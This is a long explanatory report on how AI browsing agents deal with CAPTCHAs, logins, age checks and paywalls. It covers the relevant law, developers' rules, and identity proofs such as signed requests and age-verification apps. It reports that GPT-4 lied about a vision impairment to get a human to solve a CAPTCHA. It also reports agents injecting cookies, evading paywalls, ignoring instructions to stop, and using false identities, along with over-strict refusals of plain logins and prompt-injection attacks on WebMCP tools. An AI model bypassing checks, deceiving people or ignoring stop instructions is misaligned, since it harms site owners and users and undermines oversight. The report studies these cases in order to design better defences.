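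Negotiation may settle more of these disputes than lawsuits. AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* (2026) reports that by December, Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal to give Muse access to Amazon. The talks reportedly depended on search results and advertising. Walmart and Best Buy had already become Muse partners.

### Unauthorized access in Britain and the EU

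The location of the browser might matter less in Britain. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain or enable access to data or programs on any computer, knowing that the access is unauthorized. A provider whose servers send a customer's browser instructions on what to press is arguably causing a computer to perform a function and enabling access. It could not defend itself merely by showing that its own machine never contacted the shop. The offense also does not require a minimum loss.

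A British court would therefore probably spend more time on authorization. The Act treats access as unauthorized if the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. The shop controls access to its servers, but it has given the customer an account, and her right to use that account may include using it through software. A letter from the shop would make it harder for the provider to claim it did not know the shop objected.

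The EU's *Directive on attacks against information systems* (2013) gives a site's terms less weight. It requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, add that breaking terms of service should not be a crime when the terms are the only reason the access counts as unauthorized. Using an agent to shop through the normal login despite a ban in the terms would thus carry fairly little criminal risk. The risk would be higher if the agent defeated a bot-detection system, which may well count as a security measure. National laws differ, and the site may still have a contract claim.

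### CAPTCHAs and copyright law

An American site can also challenge a bypass under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998 mainly to combat the copying of films, music and software, forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work". Circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The section also forbids supplying a tool that is primarily designed for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention.

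Product photographs and descriptions are usually copyrighted, so copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls can apply to shopping sites. In 2007, a federal court found in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* that Ticketmaster was likely to succeed with its claim that RMG's software circumvented a CAPTCHA protecting Ticketmaster's web pages. Using an agent to solve a CAPTCHA on a shop's page could lead to the same claim, even if the agent only reads the price.

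*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is an even more important precedent for agent developers. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while its users were away. Blizzard, the game's maker, used software called Warden to detect bots, and MDY changed Glider to avoid detection. The Ninth Circuit held MDY liable for supplying a circumvention tool because Warden controlled access to the live game world. The court did not require proof that Glider's users had infringed any copyright.

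Glider ran on the players' own computers, as Comet runs on the shopper's. That did not protect MDY, because the rule on tools applies to supplying them, regardless of who enters a server. If a developer changes an agent specifically to get past a site's detection, as Amazon's supporters say Perplexity did, the August ruling may not help the developer much against a claim under that rule.

MDY marketed Glider to players who wanted to avoid detection, while a browsing agent does thousands of tasks that involve no bypass, so a court might not consider the whole product a circumvention tool. A service that only solves CAPTCHAs would fit the rule much more easily. The site also has to show that its barrier controls access to the copyrighted work itself. If anyone can open the same product page in an ordinary browser, the defendant can argue that the barrier doesn't control access to it.

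Google raised these questions in its December 2025 suit against SerpApi, which sells data copied from Google's search results. Google alleged that SerpApi circumvents SearchGuard, a system that tries to distinguish people from bots. In October 2025, Reddit had made a related claim against SerpApi, Perplexity and others, alleging that they got around Google's protections to collect Reddit posts. Section 1201 refers to measures applied with the copyright owner's authority, which complicates Google's claim because search results consist largely of other people's work. A shop protecting photographs it took itself would not have this difficulty.

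In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York decided that using someone else's valid password is not circumvention, because the login system works as intended. A California court disagreed in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010) and let a claim about unauthorized passwords go ahead. Even under the California ruling, a customer who asks an agent to enter her own password has a good defense, because the site issued that password for her account. Handing a CAPTCHA to the user is safer still, because nobody bypasses the test.

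### Tickets

Congress passed a narrower law for event tickets, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which requires no proof of copyright. It forbids circumventing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also forbids reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it.

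The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the act. The FTC brought its first cases under the act in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. It obtained judgments of about $31 million but suspended most of that amount because the brokers could not pay.

The BOTS Act was aimed at resellers like these, but it sets no minimum number of tickets and makes no exception for personal use. Suppose a concert limits each buyer to four tickets and uses a CAPTCHA to keep bots from jumping the queue. If a fan's agent solves the CAPTCHA to buy her two tickets, it has circumvented a measure that protects the order of sale, even though she is within the limit. The FTC would probably not pursue her. A company that offered this feature to millions of fans would be a more likely target. But unlike section 1201, the act does not separately ban supplying a tool, so the FTC might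 have to show that the company itself did the circumventing, which would again raise the question of who acts when an agent clicks.

If the buyer solves the CAPTCHA herself and the agent then chooses the seats, there is probably no violation, unless the seller also has a barrier that excludes agents from the purchase.

### Age checks

Most age-check laws put the duty on the site, not on the visitor or her software. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, providers of pornographic content must use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Social networks and other services that host users' content have similar duties if they allow such material. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

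The Act also states that asking users to declare their own age is not age verification or age estimation. Typing a birth date, true or false, therefore should not get an agent into a British pornography site. The site has to use something stronger, such as a face scan or a check of an identity document. A site that lets visitors in on a birth date alone is breaking the law even if every visitor is an adult.

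The Act counts a bot as a user in some circumstances when defining user-generated content, so that posts by bots do not escape regulation. This rule covers content posted on a service. It does not establish whether an agent may complete an age check for an adult, or what a site should do when an agent arrives after an adult has already passed the check.

State laws of this kind spread quickly in the United States, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld one from Texas by six votes to three. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, had argued that the law burdened adults' right to see lawful material. The Court agreed, but considered the burden incidental to keeping children out, so it applied a less demanding standard than the challengers wanted.

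The Texas law applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must verify that "an individual attempting to access the material" is at least 18, using a digital ID, a government document or records of transactions such as a mortgage or a job. Penalties can reach $10,000 a day, with up to $250,000 more if minors get in because of a violation. Louisiana's earlier law has a similar threshold but relies on lawsuits by the people harmed.

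Neither state's law mentions AI agents. The word "individual" suggests that the site has to check the person using the agent, much as the Ninth Circuit focused on the shopper rather than Comet. A site appears to have complied if an adult proves her age and then lets an agent browse for her. It may also have complied if a 15-year-old has his agent upload his father's license, provided that the site's method was reasonable. The Texas law does not penalize the boy for getting through or prohibit supplying the software he used. Other laws might apply, such as those on the misuse of identity documents.

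The law could also apply to the agent's provider if its own servers fetch the material and show it to the boy. Texas exempts internet service providers, search engines and cloud services that merely provide access to someone else's site. The provider of a cloud browser could reasonably claim that exemption, but an agent that copies pictures from the site into a chat does more than provide access. Its provider could still argue that pornography makes up far less than a third of what its service displays.

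## How agents are told to refuse, and what they do

Courts have settled little about how agents may handle access checks, so an agent's behavior there depends mostly on its developer's rules and how reliably it follows them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity have published more about logins than about CAPTCHAs, and little about age checks or paywalls.

### The published rules

Anthropic has the plainest rule on bot checks. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists bypassing CAPTCHAs among the things Claude may not do. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* repeats the ban and adds that Claude cannot create accounts. Both limits still apply after the user has approved a plan and left Claude to work independently.

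Anthropic's rules on passwords are harder to reconcile. The safety page forbids Claude to enter sensitive data and suggests 1Password for logins, but the permissions guide says Claude will check with the user before entering sensitive information. A user can't tell from these pages whether Claude would type a password she had approved. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the extension works with her existing logins, so this uncertainty often doesn't matter.

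In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that the model behind its Operator agent asked for the user's confirmation before entering login details or responding to a CAPTCHA. Asking for confirmation is weaker than handing control to the user, because if the user approves and the agent then clicks "I am not a robot", the site receives the same click it would get from an agent running alone. The user's approval is enough for an ordinary login, though.

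For developers who build their own agents on Gemini models, Google's *Computer use* says that an action Gemini proposes may come with an internal safety system's decision to allow it, require the user's confirmation or block it. CurateClick's *2025 Complete Guide*, a third-party summary, reproduces sample instructions for an older Gemini model that prohibit automatic CAPTCHA solving. Developers can leave out sample instructions, so this is weak evidence that every Gemini agent follows such a rule.

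Windows Latest (2025) reported that Copilot in Edge could not get past passwords or multi-factor authentication, so the user had to step in. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that Comet asks for explicit permission before it logs in or completes a purchase. In *Comet for Enterprise*, Perplexity promises more broadly that the agent checks with the user before "important or sensitive actions", which may or may not cover a CAPTCHA.

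A company marked "none found" in the table may still have a rule in its usage policies or in the instructions it gives its model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The user fills in a separate form or takes over the browser | Claude may not enter sensitive data; 1Password can fill in the form | Chrome asks before its password manager logs in | The user enters the password or code | Comet asks permission first |
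| CAPTCHA | Operator's model asked first; none found for ChatGPT Work | Claude may not bypass it | A sample instruction for developers forbids solving it; none found for Chrome | None found | None found |
| Age check | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Paywall | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Reading cookies or stored data | None found, but the cloud browser starts without the user's cookies | None found | None found | None found, but Cowork leaves cookies on the user's device | None found |

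The last row needs care, because where a cookie is stored doesn't determine whether the model may read it.

### What software enforces

Unlike a limit in software, a rule that a developer trains into a model or writes into its instructions works only when the model applies it.

Edge's software limits which sites its agent can open. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes an October 2025 preview in which the agent could by default open only sites on a curated list, unless the user approved another. If Microsoft's SmartScreen filter blocked a suspicious site, the agent could not click past the warning page. ChatGPT agent also had a blocklist, which covered both the remote browser and connected apps. OpenAI says a task would not proceed with a blocked source.

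Google's system for developers falls between a rule and a limit, because Google's software classifies the action but the developer's application operates the browser. Developers can also turn off some of the safety policies. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a June 2026 note that turning them off may not remove every request for confirmation, and that applications must still handle these requests. An application that ignored a request could presumably click anyway.

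*Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports a test by hCaptcha, which sells bot detection. Testers asked five agents to carry out 20 kinds of abuse, such as resetting another person's password or trying lists of card numbers. They first asked in plain English. If an agent refused, they reworded the request and finally tried simple tricks such as encoding it. The agents completed 81 of the 89 cases that applied to them. Only Comet kept refusing, in two cases.

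One task was to log in by inserting cookies or local storage data into the browser:

- Claude Computer Use and Manus, an agent from a company of the same name, did so and got into the account.
- Gemini Computer Use tried, but its tools did not support it.
- ChatGPT Atlas did not have the ability.
- Comet refused, and helped with restoring the session instead.

The agents also tried to get past paywalls. Claude Computer Use tried several ways to avoid paying, and Manus ran its own scripts in the page.

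There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. hCaptcha profits when people worry about agents, and it published short tester notes instead of full transcripts. hCaptcha's categories also seem to overlap, since Claude Computer Use completed all 18 of its cases but three are counted under "missing feature". All five products have since changed or shut down.

hCaptcha complains that much of the safety it found was a side effect of missing features, and it wants agents to refuse on principle. That is a fair criticism of the developers' intentions. But a missing feature is more dependable than a refusal while it lasts. The danger is that a developer will add the feature later without noticing that its absence had protected anyone. An ordinary browsing agent should therefore have no tool for inserting cookies, and its model should refuse as well, in case someone finds another way to do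 it.

### How a good refusal works

Suppose the agent has put the coffee filters in the basket and the shop shows a CAPTCHA before checkout. A good refusal has five steps:

1. The agent recognizes that the page is a check and not a fault.
2. It stops, without clicking on the check or reloading the page to make it go away.
3. It tells the user what is blocking the task and how far it got.
4. It offers her a handover, or a route that the site itself provides, such as an app or a phone line.
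5. It does not look for another way in, even if she declines.

The first step matters because many obstacles on the web are faults that an agent should work around. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark of such obstacles, sorts them into nine families. When a page has moved or is out of date, the agent can reasonably search for the current one. *AgentHeal* puts CAPTCHAs and logins in a separate group called user-gated. A CAPTCHA needs human intervention "rather than unauthorized automated bypass", and a login needs credentials from the user.

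The exchange with the user can be brief. She writes, "Reorder the filters I bought in March." The agent answers, "They're in your basket for $12. The shop wants to confirm that a person is here before checkout, so I've stopped. You can take over and do the check, or order in the shop's app." She solves the puzzle and writes, "Done." The agent makes sure the basket hasn't changed and asks her to approve the payment.

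It is not always obvious what counts as another way in. The agent may suggest a different shop, since that shop can set its own conditions, but it should not try to reach the same checkout by another route. At a newspaper's paywall, it can offer to use the user's subscription or ask whether her library provides access, but it should not look for a pirated copy. Archived copies are a harder case. *SCOPE* (2025), which studies how to make agents more effective, counts it as a failure when a blocked agent doesn't try one. An archive is a sensible place to find a public page that has gone offline, but if the site has just refused the agent, reading the archived copy gets around the refusal.

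If an age check needs a document or a face scan, the user should take over from the agent, which is fairly simple on her own computer. With a cloud browser, the site may not be able to use her camera, and she may have to finish the check on her phone if the site permits it. She should also leave any page that shows her passport before she returns control.

Handing control to the user doesn't always get the task past a bot check, even when the user answers correctly, because many checks also depend on the browser. In *ChatGPT Agent not passing Cloudflare verification for chatgpt.com*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that Cloudflare's check kept the agent out of sites including Shopify. One had used the agent to log in to Zotero, a reference manager, about two months earlier and could no longer do so. If a handover fails this way, the agent should suggest that the user finish in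 their own browser, and should not try to make the remote browser look more ordinary.

### What agents do when a check blocks them

In the best-known early case, GPT-4 lied to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes the safety test, which was run by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with the CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal this and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA, so a human passed the check, but that human was not the visitor. Researchers carried out some of the steps by hand, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4 could have done this alone.

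In July 2025, a Reddit user posted screenshots of ChatGPT agent clicking an "I am not a robot" box while narrating its work. Futurism reported that the agent seemed to be using a link-conversion site. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified the screenshots or confirmed any harm. So the episode is only modest evidence of what the agent could do.

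#### Controlled tests

In January and February 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues ran a much larger test, reported in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). They built websites with different defenses and asked six agents to publish a post on each. The agents made 1,079 of the 1,449 visits, and people and older automation tools made the rest.

Claude in Chrome passed every check when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it did not pass a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to a missed click, but they report in their appendix that Claude in Chrome refused the same CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. Both explanations may be true, for different visits. Models that refused cited safety guidelines against circumventing such tests. The study recorded refusals as "blocked", so its main results do not show whether an agent refused to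 solve the puzzle or was unable to.

The wording of the request also matters. The standard prompt told agents to act as a normal human user would and follow the check's on-screen instructions. An agent that solved a CAPTCHA was therefore doing what the user had asked, and might have stopped without that instruction. An alternative prompt explicitly allowed bypass techniques but did not raise the overall success rate.

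Both prompts told the agents to give up and report that they were blocked if they had no access after 15 seconds or one retry, but some kept trying. Skyvern, a commercial agent, sometimes reloaded the page in an apparent endless loop, or entered made-up details to open an account with the CAPTCHA's maker. ChatGPT agent sometimes went to neighboring test sites and clicked buttons there, apparently to get access. These attempts failed, but they violated a direct instruction to stop, which is more worrying than solving a puzzle on request.

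In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to log in to seven test pages and solve any challenge that appeared, with 20 attempts per page. Comet declined every attempt and mentioned concerns about bypassing authentication. It refused even when the page showed only a plain login form with no puzzle. This is stricter than Perplexity's published practice of asking permission. The instruction to solve challenges may have made the whole request look suspicious. Other agents' results depended less on how well the model reasoned than on the solving tools, browser and account it used.

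#### Recognizing a check without stopping

An example in *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, shows that an agent can identify a check correctly and still try to pass it. The agent had to apply for a rental apartment on the property site Zillow. It identified the page as bot protection and noted that it could not easily get past it. Some turns later, it observed that the test existed to detect automated visitors, and in the same turn sent the page simulated touches and clicks, which had no effect. The agent then moved to a different rental site, typed a search and went idle without applying for anything.

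This agent completed only the first step of a good refusal. The user had asked for Zillow, so the agent should have told them about the problem before switching to another rental site, although the switch itself did not bypass the check.

Other studies suggest that such persistence was common in 2025. The SCOPE study found more than 180 cases in which an agent used up its retries on a blocked site, often by clicking the verify button or refreshing the page. *BrowserArena* (2025) sorts agents' attempts to avoid CAPTCHAs on the travel site Expedia into seven strategies, including reloading the page and looking for other links to the same site. Most of the models in these studies are old, and newer ones may stop sooner.

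Two reports from 2026 describe agents doing more serious things than clicking a box. In June, an agent reportedly got access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had used false identities.

#### How benchmarks score a refusal

Some of this persistence may come from how developers measure progress. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) compares evaluations that use a popular set of web tasks. The evaluations of two agents, Wilbur and Agent-E, count a CAPTCHA as a failed task, while others do not report such cases. If a test counts every blocked task as a failure, an agent that hands over to the user gets the same score as one that crashes, and an agent that defeats the CAPTCHA scores higher than both. A developer who trains or selects models on such scores will tend to reward bypassing CAPTCHAs, even if the company forbids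 it on its help page.

*Emergence WebVoyager* calls it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to bypass CAPTCHAs. A better test would give credit for a correct handover to the user and take points away for continued attempts. AgentHeal puts user-gated obstacles in a separate group, which would let a scorer expect agents to keep trying when a page has moved but ask for help at a login.

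### Objections to refusing

#### Users can switch to laxer products

A developer whose agent refuses CAPTCHAs may lose customers to one whose agent solves them. Hyperbrowser, which rents out browsers for agents, offers CAPTCHA solving on its paid plans, and its *Gemini Computer Use* mentions the feature for customers who run Gemini in those browsers. Ousat and colleagues note that Browser Use and Skyvern also document their own CAPTCHA-solving systems. A model's rules may therefore matter less than the product around it, because if the browser service handles the CAPTCHA, Gemini may never have to decide whether to solve it.

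One company's refusal will not stop a ticket reseller, who can buy solutions for a fraction of a cent each. But it can keep an ordinary user from unknowingly breaking a site's conditions, and it protects the developer from the kind of claim Blizzard won against MDY. Many people are unlikely to switch products over a half-minute handover. People who meet checks all day have more reason to switch, but an arrangement with the sites they use most would serve them better.

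#### Handovers can exclude disabled users

When an agent hands a visual puzzle back to a blind user, she still cannot see it. Someone who uses an agent because she cannot control a mouse has a similar problem, since taking over the browser means doing what she needed the agent to do. As stated in its help pages, Anthropic's ban on bypassing CAPTCHAs makes no exception for either user.

A developer can reduce this burden without letting the agent answer the test. A user who can see the pictures but can't click could tell the agent which squares to select. A human would still have passed the test, because the agent would only do the clicking. The blind user still depends on the site's own alternatives, such as an audio version. If the site offers none that she can use, a strict rule shuts her out. The site is mainly to blame, but a developer that knows about the problem and makes no provision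 for disabled users shares some responsibility.

#### Refusals are inconsistent

The tests support this objection. Claude in Chrome refused to solve a CAPTCHA 20 times in one configuration but solved it in another, while Comet would not fill in a login form. Users can't plan around an agent that sometimes stops and sometimes continues, and site operators can't rely on it either.

Agents' inconsistency is a reason to enforce the rule in software where possible. The most common CAPTCHAs load from a few known providers, so the agent's software could detect them and hand control to the user without relying on the model. It would miss unusual checks and might sometimes interrupt the user over a CAPTCHA that the task didn't require. But it would act the same way each time, whichever model the agent was running.

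An agent can hand over a check only if it knows the check is there, and many checks don't appear on the page. Ousat and colleagues examined 350,174 landing pages of popular websites and found at least one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 of them, or about 10%. In two-thirds of those cases the service was reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background and never shows a puzzle. A rule against solving CAPTCHAs does not cover background scoring, but the agent can still avoid disguising itself, so that any score it gets reflects its real browser and behavior.

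## Proving what an agent or its user is, instead of disguising it

A site can have trouble recognizing even an agent that doesn't disguise itself. The coffee-filter shop may want to serve one company's shopping agent but not a reseller's software, and both may send requests that look like Chrome's. Some newer methods let the company behind an agent identify itself in a way that no one else can copy. Other methods let a user prove a single fact about herself, such as her age, without giving her name.

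### The user-agent string

With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. On Windows, Chrome's string gives the operating system and Chrome's own name and version, but it also starts with `Mozilla/5.0` and ends with `Safari/537.36`.

Chrome's user-agent string includes the names Mozilla and Safari because browser makers spent years copying each other's strings so that sites would send their browsers the full version of a page. An agent can add its own name to the string, and Perplexity declined to give Amazon a label of roughly this kind. But the string doesn't prove what sent it, because a scraper can copy an honest agent's string and an agent can copy Chrome's.

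Sites also recognize some agents by their network addresses. Meunier and Major (2026) explain why this works poorly in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. An agent on rented cloud machines uses addresses that belong to the cloud company, and little connects them to the agent's operator. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

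### Signed requests

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their proposal, usually called Web Bot Auth, builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general IETF standard from 2024 for signing web requests. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few items. These include the site's host name, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
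3. The software sends the signature with the request.
4. The site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and verifies the signature.
5. The site applies its own policy, which may be to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

A request to the shop might then carry the line `Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"`. A scraper can copy that line, but it can't produce a new matching signature without the private key.

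A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show whether the operator is honest or whether the request is authorized. It doesn't identify the user either, and they warn that tying a key to one person would let sites track that person. At the shop, the cookie identifies the customer's account and the signature identifies the agent's operator, but neither proves that the customer asked for this order. The agent's signatures remain valid even if it is following instructions in a malicious review instead of the customer's.

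Signatures can also leak. A minimal signature covers the site's host name but not the page or the action, so anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until then, a signature is in effect a bearer credential, and the case for isolating such credentials applies to it too. The operator can reduce the risk by also signing the page's path and the type of request. If a thief gets the private key, the operator can only remove the public key from its list and wait for sites to refresh their copies.

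Signing is simplest for a cloud browser, because the private key can stay on the provider's servers. It is harder for an extension in the user's own browser. If the provider shipped the same private key to millions of laptops, any user could extract it and sign as the provider. The extension would probably have to request each signature from the provider's server, or use a different key on each device, which brings back the tracking problem.

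#### Who uses it

Web Bot Auth was still unfinished in late 2026, since the IETF working group took over the draft on September 1. Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog, gives April 30 as the group's target for submitting its specifications, a date the group evidently missed.

Some companies adopted the standard early. Cloudflare verifies signatures for sites that use its network. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since replaced, signed its requests from 2025, and that October Amazon added signing to AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser it rents to developers. Meunier and Major mention deployments that still send one of the headers in an older format, a common result of early adoption. They also note that most web requests are unsigned, and that a site can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature.

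A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish a machine-readable description of its agent, including its purpose and how many requests to expect. A shop could use this to tell a shopping agent from a crawler, as long as the operator describes its agent truthfully.

### Proving one fact without a name

Some checks concern the user, and a company's signature can't satisfy them. A trusted organization can sign a statement such as "this visitor passed a bot test" for the visitor to show to sites. But if she shows the same statement everywhere, sites can link her visits, and the organization that issued it can help them identify her.

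Blind signatures prevent this. One version of Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards published in June 2024, uses them. An attester checks something about the visitor or her device, an issuer signs a token without seeing it, and the site accepts the token.

A toy example shows how an issuer can sign something it can't see. Suppose the issuer's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. All results are remainders after division by 33.

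1. The visitor's software chooses a token, 2, and a secret blinding number, 5. It calculates 2 × 5³ = 250, which leaves 19, and sends 19 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs by calculating 19⁷, which leaves 13, and returns 13.
3. The software removes the blinding number. Dividing by 5 here means multiplying by 20, because 5 × 20 leaves 1. The result, 13 × 20, leaves 29.
4. The visitor gives the site the token 2 and the signature 29. The site calculates 29³, which leaves 2, so the signature is valid.

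The issuer saw 19 and 13, while the site saw 2 and 29. Without the blinding number, the issuer can't match the two pairs even if the site shows it the token. A reader could easily work out the private key from the public one in this example, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can do that with them.

Apple has built a version of this, called Private Access Tokens, into its devices since 2022. Apple vouches that the device is genuine, and the site can then skip the CAPTCHA. A browsing agent that works in Safari on its user's Mac would probably get the same tokens as she does, without forging anything, because the device is genuine. But a site would be wrong to treat the token as proof that a human is present, since an agent can run on a genuine laptop while the owner is asleep.

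### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a stronger proof. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, after checking that she is a real person it has not enrolled before. She can then prove to any site that she holds one. Each site sees a different pseudonym for her, so two sites can't tell from their records that she is the same person.

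This would help with the ticket reseller who opens thousands of accounts. A ticket seller could allow four tickets per pseudonym, and every account the reseller opened with one credential would share that limit.

Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their personhood credentials to vouch for AI agents. A CAPTCHA is supposed to show that a human is present, while a credential presented by an agent shows that a human vouches for it. The credential is arguably the better check for a concert sale, because fans mostly care that each person gets a fair share. It would not satisfy a bank that wants the account holder herself to approve a transfer.

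The paper is a proposal, not a technical standard. The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which issues a credential after scanning a person's iris. Many people will understandably be reluctant to have their eyes scanned to buy concert tickets.

### The EU's age-verification app

Proofs of age are closer to everyday use. The European Commission has built a free app that lets people show a site whether they are above an age limit. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) explains that the user proves her age once to an organization chosen by her country, which could be a bank or a post office. In the European Commission's *Threat Model*, the issuer then gives the app a batch of signed proofs, each stating only that the person is over 18. When a site asks for proof, the app presents one, and the site checks it against an EU list of genuine issuers.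 The site doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer never learns where she used the proof.

Yivi, a competing wallet project, objected in *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* that an earlier version of the design showed the site the credential itself, so sites that received the same credential could link a user's visits. Using each proof only once avoids this, but Bednar (2026), in *EU Age Control*, replied that the user's privacy then depends on how the app behaves and not on mathematics. In August 2026 the European Commission changed the specification, and its *EU Age Verification Blueprint* now requires a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the site that the app holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. That answers most of the criticism, but the app may still fall back on showing the credential itself, and then the earlier objection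 applies again.

Seven countries were piloting the age verification app in 2026, and the European Commission wanted it available throughout the EU by the end of the year. Duffy (2026), in *Europe rolls out online age verification app to protect young people*, reports that sites may use another method if they can prove it is equally effective.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to order wine from a shop that accepts the app. The agent stops at the age check, her phone asks her to approve, and once she does, the shop receives a "yes". The agent never handles her passport or birth date. The handover takes a few seconds and meets the check's condition honestly. W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* describes a browser feature, the Digital Credentials API, that can carry such a request between the site and the user's wallet app, which gives an agent even less reason to handle the proof.

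#### Whether the adult is still the one asking

The proof shows that someone who could unlock the phone approved the request at that moment. As with a typed birth date, the shop may then treat anyone who uses the session as an adult. An agent increases this risk because nobody has to be at the screen. It could keep working overnight in a session marked as adult and post what it finds in a chat that the whole family reads.

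The wine shop can deal with this fairly well by asking for a new proof at each payment. The woman taps her phone once per order, and her teenage son can't complete an order without it. Asking for proof each time is much less practical on a site where every page is restricted. Such a site could let the adult status expire after, say, 30 minutes, which would limit how long someone else could use it but wouldn't prevent them from using it. Requiring a fingerprint for each approval would show that the phone's owner agreed, but not who reads the page afterwards. Only constant monitoring, such as a camera that stays on, could show that, and it would destroy the privacy the app was designed to protect.

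All this assumes the agent can't operate the phone. If the age app and the agent run on the same device, the approval needs the same protection as a passkey.

#### Lent and sold proofs

A 15-year-old can also ask an adult to approve the request for him. An EU official quoted in Geo News' *EU says age-check app 'ready' in push to protect children online* (2026) conceded that children might ask an "older sister" for help, but argued that this misses the point because the aim is to protect them from "unintended exposure". That is a reasonable reply for a child who stumbles on a pornography site. It is weaker for the Kids Act that the Commission proposed in September 2026, which would ban children under 13 from social media, because many of those children want to get in.

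Lending can also become a business. Bednar warns of relay attacks, which he argues the protocol can't stop. The boy's software forwards the site's request to a server, an adult somewhere else approves it on his own phone, and the site receives a genuine "yes". An agent could do the forwarding in a second or two without the boy understanding how it works.

Strong privacy makes this harder to detect. If nobody can link two proofs, nobody can notice that one person has approved 5,000 visits this week. Issuers can still limit how many proofs they give each adult. If the limit were 30 a month, a service selling 10,000 approvals a month would need at least 334 willing adults, but so low a limit would also annoy honest adults who often visit restricted sites. Personhood credentials handle repeated use better, since a site can recognize a returning pseudonym and block it without knowing whose it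 is. They don't stop someone from selling the whole credential. Short expiry dates and repeated identity checks make such a sale less valuable, but they also make the credential less convenient to use.

The proofs are still useful even though people can lend them. People lend identity cards too, and shops still ask for them. But because lending is possible, an agent's developer should treat forwarding a proof request to a stranger as a bypass, just like paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA.

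### WebMCP

A site that welcomes agents can also use WebMCP, a draft that W3C is developing, to declare tools that they may call. The shop's page might register a tool named `reorder_item`, with a short description, two inputs (the past order and the quantity) and the code to run. The agent reads the list of tools and calls this one with "March" and "1" instead of hunting for the right button. Because the tools are meant for agents, it has no reason to imitate a human.

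WebMCP doesn't identify the agent or limit its permissions. Bitwarden's *Browser WebMCP and credential security for AI agents* points out that the agent still works in the user's session, and that a tool's description is not an enforceable permission. A tool described as "view orders" could also place an order. Bitwarden sells credential management, but its point follows from how the tools work.

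*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the June 2026 draft against a hostile script inside the page, such as a compromised advertising script. The browser treats that script as the shop's own, so the script could delete or replace the shop's tools. It succeeded in all 20 attempts at each. Neither attack succeeded after the researchers had the browser give a secret handle to whichever script registers a tool and require that handle for any later change to the tool.

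The script could still register its own tool and hide instructions for the agent in the tool's description or result. The table shows how many of 80 attacks succeeded with different defenses.

| Where the instructions were | No defense | Trust labels from the browser | Text removed by a fixed rule | Text inspected by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 69 | 71 | 25 | 0 |
| Tool result | 42 | 38 | 2 | 2 |

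The labels barely helped, because the hostile script registers its tool by the same process as the shop and gets the same label. Removing descriptions worked only when the tool's name had little to do with the task. When the name sounded like an essential step, 70% of attacks succeeded, because the agent called the tool based on its name.

The second model, which could read text but not call tools, did best against fixed attacks. But an attacker who knew its instructions and could revise the text got 15 of 16 attacks past it, usually after a single rewrite, by moving the malicious instruction into the tool's name. Lee and colleagues suggest making the agent wait until software has checked everything about a tool, including its name.

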